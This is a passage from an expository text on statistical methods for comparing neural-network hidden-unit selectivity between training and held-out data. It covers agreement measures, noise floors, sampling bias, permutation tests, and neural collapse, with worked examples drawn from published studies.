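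Researchers have used this kind of plot to check whether whole classifiers generalise. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, closely following the original collection procedures. They then plotted each classifier's accuracy on the new test set against its accuracy on the original one, with a 95 per cent interval for each point.

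All the models lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The points followed a straight line with a slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 (95 per cent interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 on ImageNet (1.07 to 1.19). Because both slopes are above 1, better models lost less. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, while a much simpler method fell from 85.6 to 73.1.

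The tilt helped test whether years of tuning models on the original test sets had inflated their scores. If it had, the later, more accurate models should have lost the most accuracy on the new images, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have caused a drop of about the same size in every model, which would shift the points without flattening their slope. They thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder.

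The original plot measured the ImageNet gap correctly but could not show its cause. A later experiment explained much of it. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by the share of human annotators who agreed with each image's label, which they estimated from as few as ten annotators per image. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, pointed out that a high estimate for an image from a poorer pool is more often due to luck. When they showed each image to 40 annotators, the average share was 85.2 per cent for the original images and 80.7 per cent for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained.

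Randomly splitting one collection into training and held-out data avoids having to match new images to old ones, which makes a gap between hidden units' values on the two sets easier to interpret. The gap is harder to interpret in another respect, because each of Recht and colleagues' points was a different model, while the units of one layer all belong to the same network.

### Mean difference and limits of agreement

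The correlation coefficient, which is usually printed beside a scatter plot, is a poor measure of whether the training and held-out values agree. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, explain that correlation is perfect when the points lie on any straight line, whereas agreement requires them to lie on the identity line. They used two types of meter to measure how fast 17 people could breathe out. The readings had a correlation of 0.94, yet the meters could easily disagree by nearly 80 litres per minute, which Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for clinical use.

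The following five units, with invented class selectivity values, show the same problem.

| Unit | Training | Held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.57 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.69 | −0.11 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 |

The correlation between training and held-out selectivity is 0.9999 because the points lie almost exactly on a straight line. However, that line is held-out selectivity = 0.02 + 0.84 × training selectivity, while the identity line has a slope of 1. Every unit is less selective on held-out data.

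Bland and Altman's alternative starts from the differences. Let $x_u$ be the training value of unit $u$, $y_u$ its held-out value, and $d_u=y_u-x_u$ its gap. For $n$ units, the mean difference and the standard deviation of the differences are

$$\bar d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n}d_u,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{u=1}^{n}(d_u-\bar d)^2},$$

and the 95 per cent limits of agreement are

$$\bar d\pm1.96\,s.$$

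If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95 per cent of units should have a difference between these limits. In the example, $\bar d$ is −0.06 and $s$ is 0.038, so the limits are −0.135 and 0.015. Someone who needs each unit's held-out value to be within 0.05 of its training value would conclude that the training values aren't good enough. Bland and Altman recommend choosing this tolerance in advance, because it depends on how the values will be used.

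The limits also assume that the mean and spread of the differences stay the same across the range, as *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* notes in its review of medical studies. The five units violate this assumption, since the gap grows from −0.01 to −0.11. To check the assumption, Bland and Altman plot each difference against the average of the two values. They warn against plotting it against either value alone, because the difference is calculated from that value and the two are therefore automatically related.

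A straight line fitted to this second plot measures the trend. *Reliability of pressure-volume loop parameters derived from transthoracic echocardiography* used such a line to test whether disagreement between heart measurements depended on how large the measurements were. For the five units, the slope is −0.17, so the gap widens by about 0.017 for each 0.1 increase in average selectivity.

Such a trend can arise for a reason unrelated to generalisation. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* shows that a trend appears whenever the two sets of values have different variances. If the held-out set is much smaller than the training set, chance errors spread the held-out values more widely, and the differences tend to rise with the average even if the units respond identically to both kinds of data. Using equal numbers of examples per class makes the chance errors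 about the same size on both sides and largely removes this false trend.

If the gap grows in proportion to the score, Bland and Altman suggest taking logarithms of the values before calculating the limits, then converting the results back to ratios. For the five units, this gives limits of 0.83 and 0.96, so a unit should keep between 83 and 96 per cent of its training selectivity. That describes these units better than a single range of −0.135 to 0.015, which allows a unit with a training value of 0.80 to gain selectivity. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so units with no selectivity need separate treatment.

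### Lin's concordance coefficient

A single number can combine scatter with distance from the identity line. The statistician Lin proposed one in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989):

$$\rho_c=\frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar x-\bar y)^2},$$

where $s_{xy}$ is the covariance of the training and held-out values, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are their means. It is 1 only if every point lies on the identity line. For the five units,

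$$\rho_c=\frac{2\times0.0378}{0.0450+0.0318+0.0036}=0.94.$$

This calculation divides the sums of squares and products by $n$, as Lin did. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (Vallejos, 2026) divides by $n-1$, which would give 0.95. The choice makes little difference with 256 units, but a report on a small layer should state which divisor it uses.

Vallejos also expresses the coefficient as the ordinary correlation multiplied by a bias factor, which is 1 when the two sets of values have the same mean and spread. The correlation for the five units is almost exactly 1, so nearly all of the coefficient's shortfall from 1 comes from the bias factor. About three-quarters of that is due to the lower mean on held-out data and a quarter to the narrower spread.

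The coefficient measures disagreement relative to how much the units differ from one another, so it is hard to compare between layers. If the five units all lost 0.06, their concordance would be 0.96. In a layer with training values of 0.44, 0.47, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.56, the same loss would give a concordance of only 0.50, even though the mean difference would be −0.06 in both layers. Concordance can also be the same when the size of the disagreement differs. Two simulated cases in *A novel graphical evaluation of agreement* had the same concordance of 0.85, although the limits of agreement were about twice as wide in one as in the other.

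Dead units inflate the coefficient for the same reason. Adding five units that score 0 on both data sets to the original five raises the concordance from 0.94 to 0.98 and halves the mean difference to −0.03, even though the five working units generalise no better. Units below the minimum level of activity should therefore be left out of the calculation.

Verbal labels for the coefficient are best avoided because published scales disagree. *Infrared Imaging of the Brain-Eyelid Thermal Tunnel* mentions a scale on which values above 0.8 are excellent, then uses one on which 0.90 to 0.94 is only moderate. The five units would be rated excellent on the first scale and moderate on the second. *Comparison between electromagnetic transponders and radiographic imaging for prostate localization* describes a still stricter proposal, which applies the labels to the lower end of the coefficient's 95 per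 cent interval.

Significance tests don't solve this either. According to *Myocardial blood flow quantification by Rb-82 cardiac PET/CT*, a paired t-test can reject a reproducible method over a small difference between means, while a test of whether the slope is 1 and the intercept 0 can miss real disagreement in highly scattered data. The mean difference and its limits are the most useful numbers to report because they are in the same units as the measure. Concordance is a reasonable addition when the layers compared have a similar spread of values.

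### Finding the noise floor

Even if a network treated training and held-out images in exactly the same way, the points wouldn't all lie on the identity line, because two finite samples of images give slightly different class averages. The noise floor is the scatter that this produces. To measure it, an investigator can:

1. Draw two training subsets with no images in common, each with as many images per class as the held-out set.
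2. Calculate every unit's score on each subset, using the same checkpoint and settings as in the main comparison.
3. Plot one subset's scores against the other's, on the same axes as the main plot.
4. Repeat with other subsets and record the mean difference and the standard deviation of the differences each time.

The network was trained on both subsets, so memorisation can't affect one more than the other. The main comparison should then be between one of these subsets and the held-out set, so that the numbers of images match.

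The size of the subsets matters because results vary more on smaller samples. *MS MARCO* (2021) used random resampling to test the stability of search system rankings. The ranks of the top system on the public leaderboard were more spread out on a private set of 45 queries than on the public set of 5,793. For the same reason, two halves of MNIST's training data, with 30,000 images each, would give a noise floor that is too low for a test set of 10,000. The 60,000 training images provide about six separate subsets of the right size, and Tiny ImageNet's training images provide nine.

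If the held-out set is more than half the size of the training set, the training set is too small to provide two separate subsets as large as the held-out set. In one of Leon's tasks, for example, both sets had 200 examples. The solution is to compare two halves of the training data with each other, then one of those halves with half of the held-out data, so that every subset has 100 examples.

Suppose the differences between two training subsets have a standard deviation of 0.03, and those between a training subset and the held-out set have one of 0.05. Chance accounts for part of the larger scatter. Independent sources of scatter add as squares, so the remainder is

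$$\sqrt{0.05^2-0.03^2}=0.04.$$

This suggests that the gap between training and new data really varies from unit to unit, typically by about 0.04 around the average gap. If both standard deviations were 0.03, the scatter would not be evidence of real differences between units, even if the main plot looked untidy.

Bland and Altman's breathing data show how much this check can matter. They took two readings per person with each meter, and the differences between repeat readings had a standard deviation of 21.6 litres per minute on one meter and 28.2 on the other. If the meters differed only by random error, the differences between them would have a standard deviation of about 25. The actual figure was 38.8, so the meters' own inconsistency explains a large part of the disagreement, but not all of it.

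The average gap needs the same check. *The Ladder* (2015) plots the public scores of 50 leading entries in a photo-quality competition against their private scores, with a diagonal line marking equality. The entries generally had slightly larger errors on the public data. To test whether this shift could be due to chance, the paper randomly splits the private data into two halves 20 times and measures how much the scores vary. The original shift was within one standard deviation, as one would expect if the public data happened to contain a few more hard examples.

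A noise floor estimated from training data may be too low for the held-out set, because a network may respond more consistently to images it was fitted to than to new ones. One can check this by measuring how much two halves of the held-out set differ from each other, and how much two training subsets of the same size as those halves differ.

### Intervals, and why units are not independent repeats

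A layer of 256 units may give far fewer than 256 independent comparisons, because all the values come from the same images. If the held-out set happens to contain many badly written 3s, every unit that prefers 3s will tend to score lower. In the random splits of *The Ladder*, the top 50 entries mostly fell together, either above the diagonal or below it, because related classifiers made roughly the same mistakes. Units in one layer could easily shift together too, since they receive the same inputs from the previous layer.

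Correlation between units can greatly increase the uncertainty. Suppose chance alone gives each unit's gap a standard deviation of 0.04. If the units were independent, the standard error of the mean gap over 256 units would be 0.04 / 16 = 0.0025. If the chance errors of any two units had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be 0.013, about five times as large. A mean gap of −0.01 would look like strong evidence of a difference in the first case but could easily be due to chance in the second. Lin's interval for the concordance coefficient also assumes independent pairs, so it will be too narrow for the units of one network.

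*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026), a paper from a different field, compares how 65 changes to a competition entry affected its public and private scores, and finds a correlation of 0.81. The usual formula, which assumes the 65 points are independent, would give an interval of 0.71 to 0.88. The paper instead resampled related changes in groups and got 0.39 to 0.93.

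A bootstrap over images accounts for the dependence between units. For each class, the investigator resamples the training images with replacement, keeping the original sample size, and does the same for the held-out images. All units must use the same draw. The investigator then recalculates every unit's score, the mean difference, the limits and the concordance. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results for each quantity gives an approximate interval. If the held-out images come in related groups, such as frames from one video, the investigator should resample whole groups.

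Resampling requires each unit's activation for each image, not just the class averages. For 256 units and 10,000 images, that is 2.56 million numbers per data set, which an ordinary computer can easily store. Resampling also adds noise, which slightly raises the index of weakly selective units. If both data sets have the same number of images, most of this increase cancels in the difference between them, but it makes the interval for a single unit's score less reliable.

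Resampling the units instead of the images would show how the result might change if the layer contained a different random selection of its own units, which few people need to know. To learn whether another network would show the same gap, one must train several networks from different random starting weights. Individual units don't correspond across networks, so the comparison uses each network's mean gap and scatter. The bootstrap over images is still necessary, because if all the networks are measured on the same 10,000 held-out images, an unlucky sample can shift the gap in every one of them.

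## Sampling error and the selection of units as causes of a gap

Chance scatters hidden units around the identity line, and it can also shift them in one direction. The class selectivity index tends to come out too high when a data set has few examples per class, so a small held-out set can put a whole layer above the line. The units that score highest on the training data do so partly by chance, so they usually score lower on new data. Both effects occur even if a network responds to training and held-out images in the same way. Investigators therefore have to allow for them before attributing a gap to overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely).

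### Why small samples raise the class selectivity index

The index uses a unit's highest class average, which is partly just the luckiest one when there are few images.

Suppose a unit responds to all ten digits alike, with a mean activation of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.30 for each digit. Its true selectivity is 0. With ten images per digit, each class average has a standard error of 0.30 / √10 = 0.095. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed averages lies about 1.54 standard errors above the true mean, which here is 0.446. The other nine average slightly less than the true mean, at 0.284. The unit's index is then

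$$\frac{0.446-0.284}{0.446+0.284}=0.22.$$

More generally, let $K$ be the number of classes, $n$ the number of examples per class, $c$ the unit's standard deviation divided by its mean, and $e_K$ the expected highest of $K$ standard normal values (1.54 for ten classes). If $b=c\,e_K/\sqrt{n}$, the expected index of a unit with no preference is approximately

$$\frac{\frac{K}{K-1}\,b}{2+\frac{K-2}{K-1}\,b}.$$

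For ten classes and $c=1$, this gives the following values.

| Examples per class | Index of a unit with no preference |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 |
| 6,000 | 0.011 |

MNIST has about 6,000 training images and 1,000 test images per digit, so this unit would score 0.011 on the training data and 0.026 on the test data. The bias is larger for sparse units because their activations vary more relative to their mean. A unit that outputs 1 for a tenth of all images and 0 for the rest has $c=3$, and would score about 0.03 on the training data and 0.08 on the test data. The bias is also larger when there are many classes and few images of each. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, with 450 training images and 50 test images per class, so a unit with $c=1$ would score about 0.06 on the training data and 0.16 on the test data. An investigator who used all the images could report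 that selectivity rises by 0.10 on new data when the unit has no selectivity.

The bias nearly disappears for strongly selective units. If a unit averages 0.60 on 3s and 0.20 on the other digits, with a standard deviation of 0.40 and 100 images per digit, its mean for 3s is ten standard errors above the others, so chance will not give another digit a higher mean. On a plot against the identity line, a small held-out set therefore raises the points for weakly selective units and leaves those for strongly selective units roughly where they were.

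The fraction of silent responses doesn't have this bias, because it is a plain average, computed without picking a class. If a small held-out set shows higher selectivity than the training data but the same fraction of silent responses, the set's small size is a likely reason for the higher selectivity.

Using the same number of images per class from both sets makes the two biases nearly cancel in the gap, but both values remain too high, which can hide a real loss. With 100 images per class, a unit that completely lost its preference on new data could still score 0.08.

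A better remedy is to choose the preferred class on one sample and calculate the index on another:

1. Draw two separate samples, A and B, from the training data, and a held-out sample, C, of the same size as B.
2. Find each unit's preferred class on A.
3. Calculate the index on B and on C using that class in place of the highest one, even if another class has a higher average there.
4. Subtract the value on B from the value on C.

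A unit with no preference now scores about 0 on average on both B and C, and often slightly below 0 on one of them. For a weakly selective unit, the class chosen using A will sometimes be wrong, which lowers the unit's scores on B and C by about the same amount.

Sample B is needed because the training value from the sample that determined the preferred class is biased upward, while the held-out value is not. If that training value were reused, the no-preference unit above would show a false gap of −0.026 with 1,000 images per class in each set.

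### Why the most selective units score lower on new data

Researchers usually describe only the units in a layer with the highest scores, and those scores are more likely than others to be inflated by chance.

Suppose the true selectivity of a layer's units has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and each measurement adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance of the measured scores is 0.0100 + 0.0025 = 0.0125, and true differences between units account for 0.0100 / 0.0125 = 0.8 of it. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, a unit's expected score on new data is

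$$\text{mean}+0.8\times(\text{training score}-\text{mean}).$$

A unit chosen for its training score of 0.60 is therefore expected to score 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.54 on new data. The gap of −0.06 is due to regression to the mean and involves no overfitting. The effect works in both directions, so a unit with a training score of 0.10 is expected to rise to 0.14, and the layer's average doesn't change.

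Only about one unit in 256 in such a layer would reach a score of 0.60, but that is the unit someone would choose as an example. Its held-out score could vary around 0.54, mostly between 0.41 and 0.67, so one selected unit is poor evidence either way.

The factor of 0.8 equals the correlation between the units' scores on the two training subsets used to find the noise floor, so the investigator can estimate it from those subsets. The investigator can then compare the held-out scores of selected units with 0.54 instead of 0.60. If many units with training scores near 0.60 averaged 0.50 on held-out data, only 0.04 of the 0.10 drop would need another explanation.

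Another check is to pick the units with the highest held-out scores and look up their training scores. If regression to the mean is the only cause of the gap, these units' scores will drop on the training data by about as much as the scores of units selected on training data dropped on held-out data.

Neuroscientists use the term "circular analysis", or "double dipping", for selecting and measuring on the same data. For example, a researcher might use a brain scan to pick the spots that respond most to faces, then use the same scan to report how strongly those spots respond. Kriegeskorte and co-authors warned against this practice in 2009. The solution is to select on one part of the data and measure on another.

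The effect can be very large when there are many units to choose from. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for single neurons in language models that respond to one concept, such as Paris. In a representative model, the selected neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the data used to select them and about 2 on new data. The paper describes this as roughly halving, but the rounded figures give a fall of two-thirds. For several concepts, d′ on new data was below the level found for made-up "pseudo-concepts".

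This fall has little to do with memorised training examples, because the split divided the audit's own material rather than separating the model's training data from new data. Luck alone could produce a high initial value. With ten sentences about a concept and ten others, the highest-scoring of 100,000 independent neurons with no preference for the concept would typically have a d′ above 2.

Some selected neurons remain selective on held-out data. Wu and colleagues also looked for neurons whose activation tracks the size of a number. In each of the 17 models they tested, the best neuron's correlation with number was between 0.68 and 0.98 on held-out items, far above chance. However, the kind of neuron they found depended on the selection rule. Ranking neurons by linear correlation returned only those whose activation rises or falls steadily with number. When they used a rule that also allowed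 for curved relationships, they found neurons in every model that respond most to a number in the middle of the range.

### The dispute over number-selective units

Researchers disagree about whether image classifiers contain units that prefer a particular number of objects, and the dispute centres on selection rules and sample sizes. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network to recognise objects in 1.2 million photographs, without teaching it anything about numbers. They then showed it pictures of dots and recorded the responses of the last convolutional layer, counting each position in each channel's map as a separate unit, for a total of 37,632.

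Each picture showed one of 16 numbers of dots, from 1 to 30, in one of three styles. One style used ordinary round dots, another kept the dots' total area and density constant, and the third used mixed shapes within an outline of constant size. Each combination of number and style had seven pictures, for a total of 336.

For each unit, Nasr and colleagues ran a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether the unit's average activation differs between numbers, whether it differs between styles, and whether the effect of number depends on style (an interaction). They called a unit number-selective if the effect of number was significant at the 1 per cent level and neither the effect of style nor the interaction was. They found 3,601 number-selective units (9.6 per cent).

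Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that 336 pictures were far too few for so many units. They repeated the test with between 5 and 100 pictures per combination. The share of number-selective units fell to about 2 per cent with 20 pictures and to zero with 80. In an untrained network with random weights, 12.8 per cent of units counted as number-selective when tested with as few pictures as in the original study, and this share also fell rapidly as they added pictures. Zhang and Wu concluded that the number-selective units were an artefact of the small sample.

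The decline is weak evidence for that conclusion. If no unit responded to number or style, a test at the 1 per cent level would still pass about 1 per cent of units, or roughly 370, however many pictures it used. Nasr and colleagues found nearly ten times as many. If the ANOVA works as intended, the share can fall to zero only because units start to fail the conditions on style and interaction. Activations with many zeros don't fit the ANOVA's assumptions, though, so the true rate of false positives may not be exactly 1 per cent. Zhang and Wu don't report which condition excluded the units.

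A very small effect of style can exclude a unit with a strong, real preference for one number. Suppose a unit's average activation is a tenth of a standard deviation above its overall mean in one style, a tenth below it in another, and equal to it in the third. Even if the unit's response to number stays the same, the chance that the ANOVA fails to detect this effect and the unit still qualifies is about 90 per cent with seven pictures per combination, 63 per cent with 20, and 2 per cent with 80.

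The original rule is therefore flawed, mainly because it treats the lack of a significant effect as proof that style doesn't affect a unit, and a real effect is most likely to be missed with little data. The reason Zhang and Wu give is less important. The larger samples are evidence against the claim that these units respond to number regardless of how the dots look, because every unit seems to depend on style at least slightly. But they don't show that the units have no preference for a number.

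A better rule would limit the size of the style effect instead of its significance. For example, it could require number to explain ten times as much of a unit's variance as style and interaction together, measured on pictures not used to select the unit.

Nasr and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on this rule being right. They trained a small classifier on the activations of the selected units to judge whether two pictures contained the same number of dots. On new pictures, it was correct 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The selected units as a group must therefore carry information about number, but this doesn't show that any particular unit's preferred number stays the same on new pictures.

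### A network trained to recognise numbers

Zhang and Wu also trained a network of the same design to recognise the 16 numbers directly, using 200 pictures per combination (9,600 in total). It correctly identified the number in 95.6 per cent of 4,800 new pictures generated in the same way. In its last convolutional layer, 68.4 per cent of the units were number-selective. With 100 pictures per combination, the share was still about 60 per cent. Many units can evidently still meet the rule in a large sample when training has rewarded the network for giving the same answer in every style.

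Zhang and Wu then increased the variation in object size by 50 per cent. Accuracy fell to 64.2 per cent, and the share of number-selective units fell steadily to zero as the number of pictures per combination rose to 100. They took this as evidence that the network had not learned number as an abstract concept.

The fall in accuracy is good evidence for their view, but the absence of number-selective units is not. The network still did about ten times better than chance (6.25 per cent for 16 numbers). Its answers depend on the layer in which the ANOVA found no number-selective units, so that layer must still contain plenty of information about number. Accuracy also stayed high for up to four objects, and Zhang and Wu found that units selective for 1, 2 and 4 still peaked clearly at their preferred number.

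This experiment compares two kinds of new pictures. Zhang and Wu don't report the share of number-selective units on the training pictures, so the experiment doesn't provide a train–test gap. It does show that a count of "selective" units can be stable on new data from the same source but collapse after a modest change in the pictures, even though the network still performs well above chance.

### Later work on number units

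In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021), Nasr and Nieder, two members of the original group, used 600 pictures with 0 to 4 dots, or 40 pictures per combination of number and style. They still found that 10.47 per cent of units were number-selective. This seems to contradict Zhang and Wu, who found only about 2 per cent with 20 pictures per combination.

However, the chance of detecting an effect of style depends mainly on the number of pictures in each style, because the test averages over the numbers of dots. The later study had 200 pictures per style, compared with 112 in the original study and 320 in Zhang and Wu's test with 20 pictures per combination. Nasr and Nieder also added random noise to the network's activations, because all pictures of zero dots are identical. Noise makes a small effect of style harder to detect, so more units pass.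 Nasr and Nieder don't discuss Zhang and Wu's criticism, and their result is only weak evidence against it.

Later studies agree that untrained networks contain units that count as number-selective, but disagree about what this means. Zhang and Wu considered it absurd and concluded that the method was faulty. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet and presented the resulting number-tuned units as a discovery about how a number sense could begin without learning. Nasr and Nieder found that an average of 16.91 per cent of units qualified in their own untrained network over 100 repetitions, each with new random weights and pictures. Most of these units preferred numbers at the ends of the range, and their responses were much more variable than in the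 trained network.

Even random filters respond differently to pictures with different numbers of dots, so a unit can have a real preference without any training. The untrained networks therefore don't settle the dispute over sampling error, but they show that finding number-selective units in a trained network is not evidence that training created them.

The number of selective units is also a poor guide to what a network can do. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, found that 7.7 per cent of units in an untrained AlexNet were number-selective, compared with 5.7 per cent in a trained one. Linear classifiers using the two networks' activations were almost equally good at judging which of two pictures had more dots (84.5 per cent correct for the untrained network and 85.4 per cent for the trained one). In a harder task, the classifier had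 to pick the picture with the larger proportion of white dots when the other picture had more white dots in total. It was correct 49.9 per cent of the time with the untrained network, which is no better than guessing, and 60.6 per cent with the trained one.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures how selective a unit would appear if its activations were unrelated to the class labels. The researcher keeps the activations fixed, randomly reassigns the labels among the examples, and recalculates the selectivity index. After 1,000 shuffles, the share of shuffled values at least as high as the real one estimates how often chance alone would produce a value that high. The calculation also uses the highest class average in every shuffle, so the test allows for the index's upward bias.

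Testing many units requires a stricter threshold. At the 5 per cent level, about 13 of 256 units with no preference would pass. One solution is to apply each shuffle to all units and record only the highest index in the layer. A unit then counts as selective if its real index exceeds 95 per cent of those maxima. Using the same shuffled labels for every unit also preserves the correlations between units.

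*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) used this method to look for neurons that respond to particular diagnoses in TabPFN, a network for tabular data. With 192 neurons in each of 24 layers and 660 diagnosis categories, there were about three million possible neuron–diagnosis pairs. Even if no neuron were related to any diagnosis, an uncorrected test at the 5 per cent level would flag about 150,000 pairs. After correction, fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons were both significantly associated with a diagnosis and selective for it.

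The diagnosis categories overlap, since a patient with cardiogenic shock also belongs to the broader category of shock. Knauer and colleagues therefore shuffled whole patient records, so that each patient's diagnoses stayed together. Knauer and Rodner had earlier used a formula that assumes the scores are independent, and they acknowledge that it ignores this kind of overlap. Their results still show why a score needs a comparison with chance. The top neuron in one task had a selectivity of 0.62 and a p-value of 0.006, while the top neuron in another had a selectivity not much lower, at 0.53, but a p-value of 0.89.

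A unit's preference can be statistically significant on the training data and still not hold on new data. In Morcos and colleagues' shuffled-label networks, for example, a unit could pass a significance test on the training images through memorisation alone.

Comparing the number of significant units on each data set is not a reliable way to measure the gap. With 6,000 training images and 1,000 held-out images per class, a weak preference can easily be significant on the training data and not on the held-out data, even if it is equally strong on both. The count of number-selective units depended on the number of pictures for the same reason.

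To test the gap directly, the investigator can shuffle which images count as training data and which as held-out data, leaving their class labels alone:

1. Pool the training and held-out images within each class.
2. Randomly divide them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Recalculate every unit's index on both groups, and the gap between them.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and compare the real gap with the shuffled ones.

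If the network responds the same way to training and held-out images, the real gap should look like a typical shuffled gap. For the Tiny ImageNet unit described above, which has no preference, the shuffled gaps would centre on about +0.10, so a real gap of that size would be unremarkable. Related images should stay together in the shuffle, as in the bootstrap.

The same test works for selected units if each shuffle repeats the selection. For example, to test how much selectivity the 20 most selective units on training data lose on held-out data, one would pick a new top 20 from the relabelled "training" group in every shuffle. The average drop in selectivity for those units is the drop expected from chance alone.

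## Fitting to the training examples, and changes in the data, as causes of a gap

A gap too large to be due to chance probably arises because the network responds differently to the examples it was trained on, or because the new data differ from the training data in some other way.

Training can make a network respond differently to its training examples than to new ones. Each update reduces the error on particular images, and a ReLU unit's incoming weights receive an error signal only from images that activate the unit. Theunissen (2021), in *Generalization in deep learning*, concludes that each unit learns to reduce the loss on its own subpopulation of the training set. If 400 images of the digit 3 activate a unit, its weights reflect the general shape of a 3 but also peculiarities of those 400 images that new 3s don't share.

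### The effect of classification errors alone

Networks usually make more mistakes on new images, and mistakes dilute selectivity. The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a network processes every training image of ten equally common digits correctly. It processes a fraction $e$ of the held-out images exactly as if they showed another digit, and these errors spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. Let $\Delta=\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}$ be the difference between a unit's average for its preferred digit and its average for the others. On held-out data, the two averages become

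$$\mu'_{max}=\mu_{max}-e\,\Delta,\qquad \mu'_{-max}=\mu_{-max}+\frac{e}{9}\,\Delta,$$

so the difference between them shrinks by the factor $1-10e/9$. For a unit with training averages of 0.60 and 0.20, this gives:

| Error rate $e$ | Preferred digit | Other digits | Class selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 0.02 | 0.592 | 0.201 | 0.493 |
| 0.30 | 0.480 | 0.213 | 0.385 |
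| 0.90 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 |

The last row describes a network trained on shuffled labels, which classifies one new image in ten correctly by chance. The second row is closer to an ordinary network on MNIST. Its drop of 0.007 is very hard to detect because, with 1,000 held-out images per digit and a standard deviation of 0.40 within each digit, chance alone would typically move this unit's index by about 0.011.

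The model produces a curve that sags below the identity line. At an error rate of 0.30, an index of 0.20 falls by 0.06, 0.80 falls by 0.12 and 1.00 falls by 0.09. Average sparsity doesn't change, because each digit gains as many wrongly processed images as it loses. The model therefore fits a gap in selectivity without a gap in sparsity, whereas dropout left on by mistake tends to produce the opposite pattern.

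The model omits several complications. Networks confuse 4s with 9s far more often than with 0s, and a unit that responds to both 4s and 9s loses little selectivity when they do. An ambiguous image may activate units at levels between those typical of two digits. Early layers detect edges and strokes, so they may respond normally to an image that the network misclassifies. Most importantly, the model assumes that a correctly classified new image activates every unit just as a training image does.

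An investigator can partly test that last assumption by measuring the gap again on only the correctly classified images in both sets. If the network is right about all the training images and 70 per cent of the held-out ones, this filter removes the hardest held-out images but no training images, which favours the held-out set. If selectivity is still lower on the held-out set after filtering, that is therefore good evidence that something other than misclassification contributes to the gap.

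### Neural collapse on training and test data

The clearest evidence that networks respond differently to their training images than to new ones comes from research on "neural collapse", which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Kothapalli (2022) explains in *Neural Collapse* that it appears when training continues after the network has stopped making errors on the training data. Activations in the last hidden layer then move toward the average for each class, until all training images of a class produce nearly the same activations.

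Most studies of neural collapse looked only at training data. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, asked whether it also happens on new images, which first required defining it for them. On training data, collapse means that every image's activations approach a single point for its class as training continues indefinitely. For test data, the paper defines a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, each new image's activations approach the point for its most probable class. In the weak version, they approach one of the class points, but possibly the wrong one. Both definitions require this for training sets of any size.

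Strong collapse on test data is practically impossible, because it would mean that a network trained on only ten images could classify new images as well as the best possible classifier. Weak collapse is possible in principle, since added layers could turn the network's decision into a fixed code for each class, but Hui and colleagues considered it unlikely in standard networks.

Real training stops at some point, so they measured the degree of collapse with a ratio:

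$$\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h(x)-\mu_y\rVert^2\text{ over images}}{\text{average of }\lVert\mu_i-\mu\rVert^2\text{ over classes}}.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of last-layer activations for image $x$, $\mu_i$ is the average of these lists over class $i$, $\mu_y$ is that average for the image's own class, and $\mu$ is the mean of the class averages. The numerator is the variance within classes and the denominator is the variance between them, so a ratio near 0 means the classes have collapsed. The class averages come from the training images when measuring collapse on training data, and from the test images when measuring strong collapse on test data. For weak collapse, a clustering algorithm finds groups in the test activations, and the ratio uses each image's distance from the nearest group's centre.

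Hui and colleagues trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 80,000 updates with batches of 128 images, or about 205 passes through the training data. They used no augmentation, which removes one of the false causes of a gap. The ratio for the training images fell towards 0. For the test images, both versions of the ratio levelled off well above 0, with the weak version lower than the strong one. Across five image data sets and several types of network, collapse never occurred on the test images, and their ratio was always higher than that of the training images. Collapse was sometimes incomplete on the training images too, for example with a VGG network on CIFAR-10.

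They then varied the size of the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images and stopped each run when the training loss reached one millionth. With more training images, the ratio fell for the test images and rose for the training images, so the gap narrowed. A second type of network showed the same pattern on subsets of FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images.

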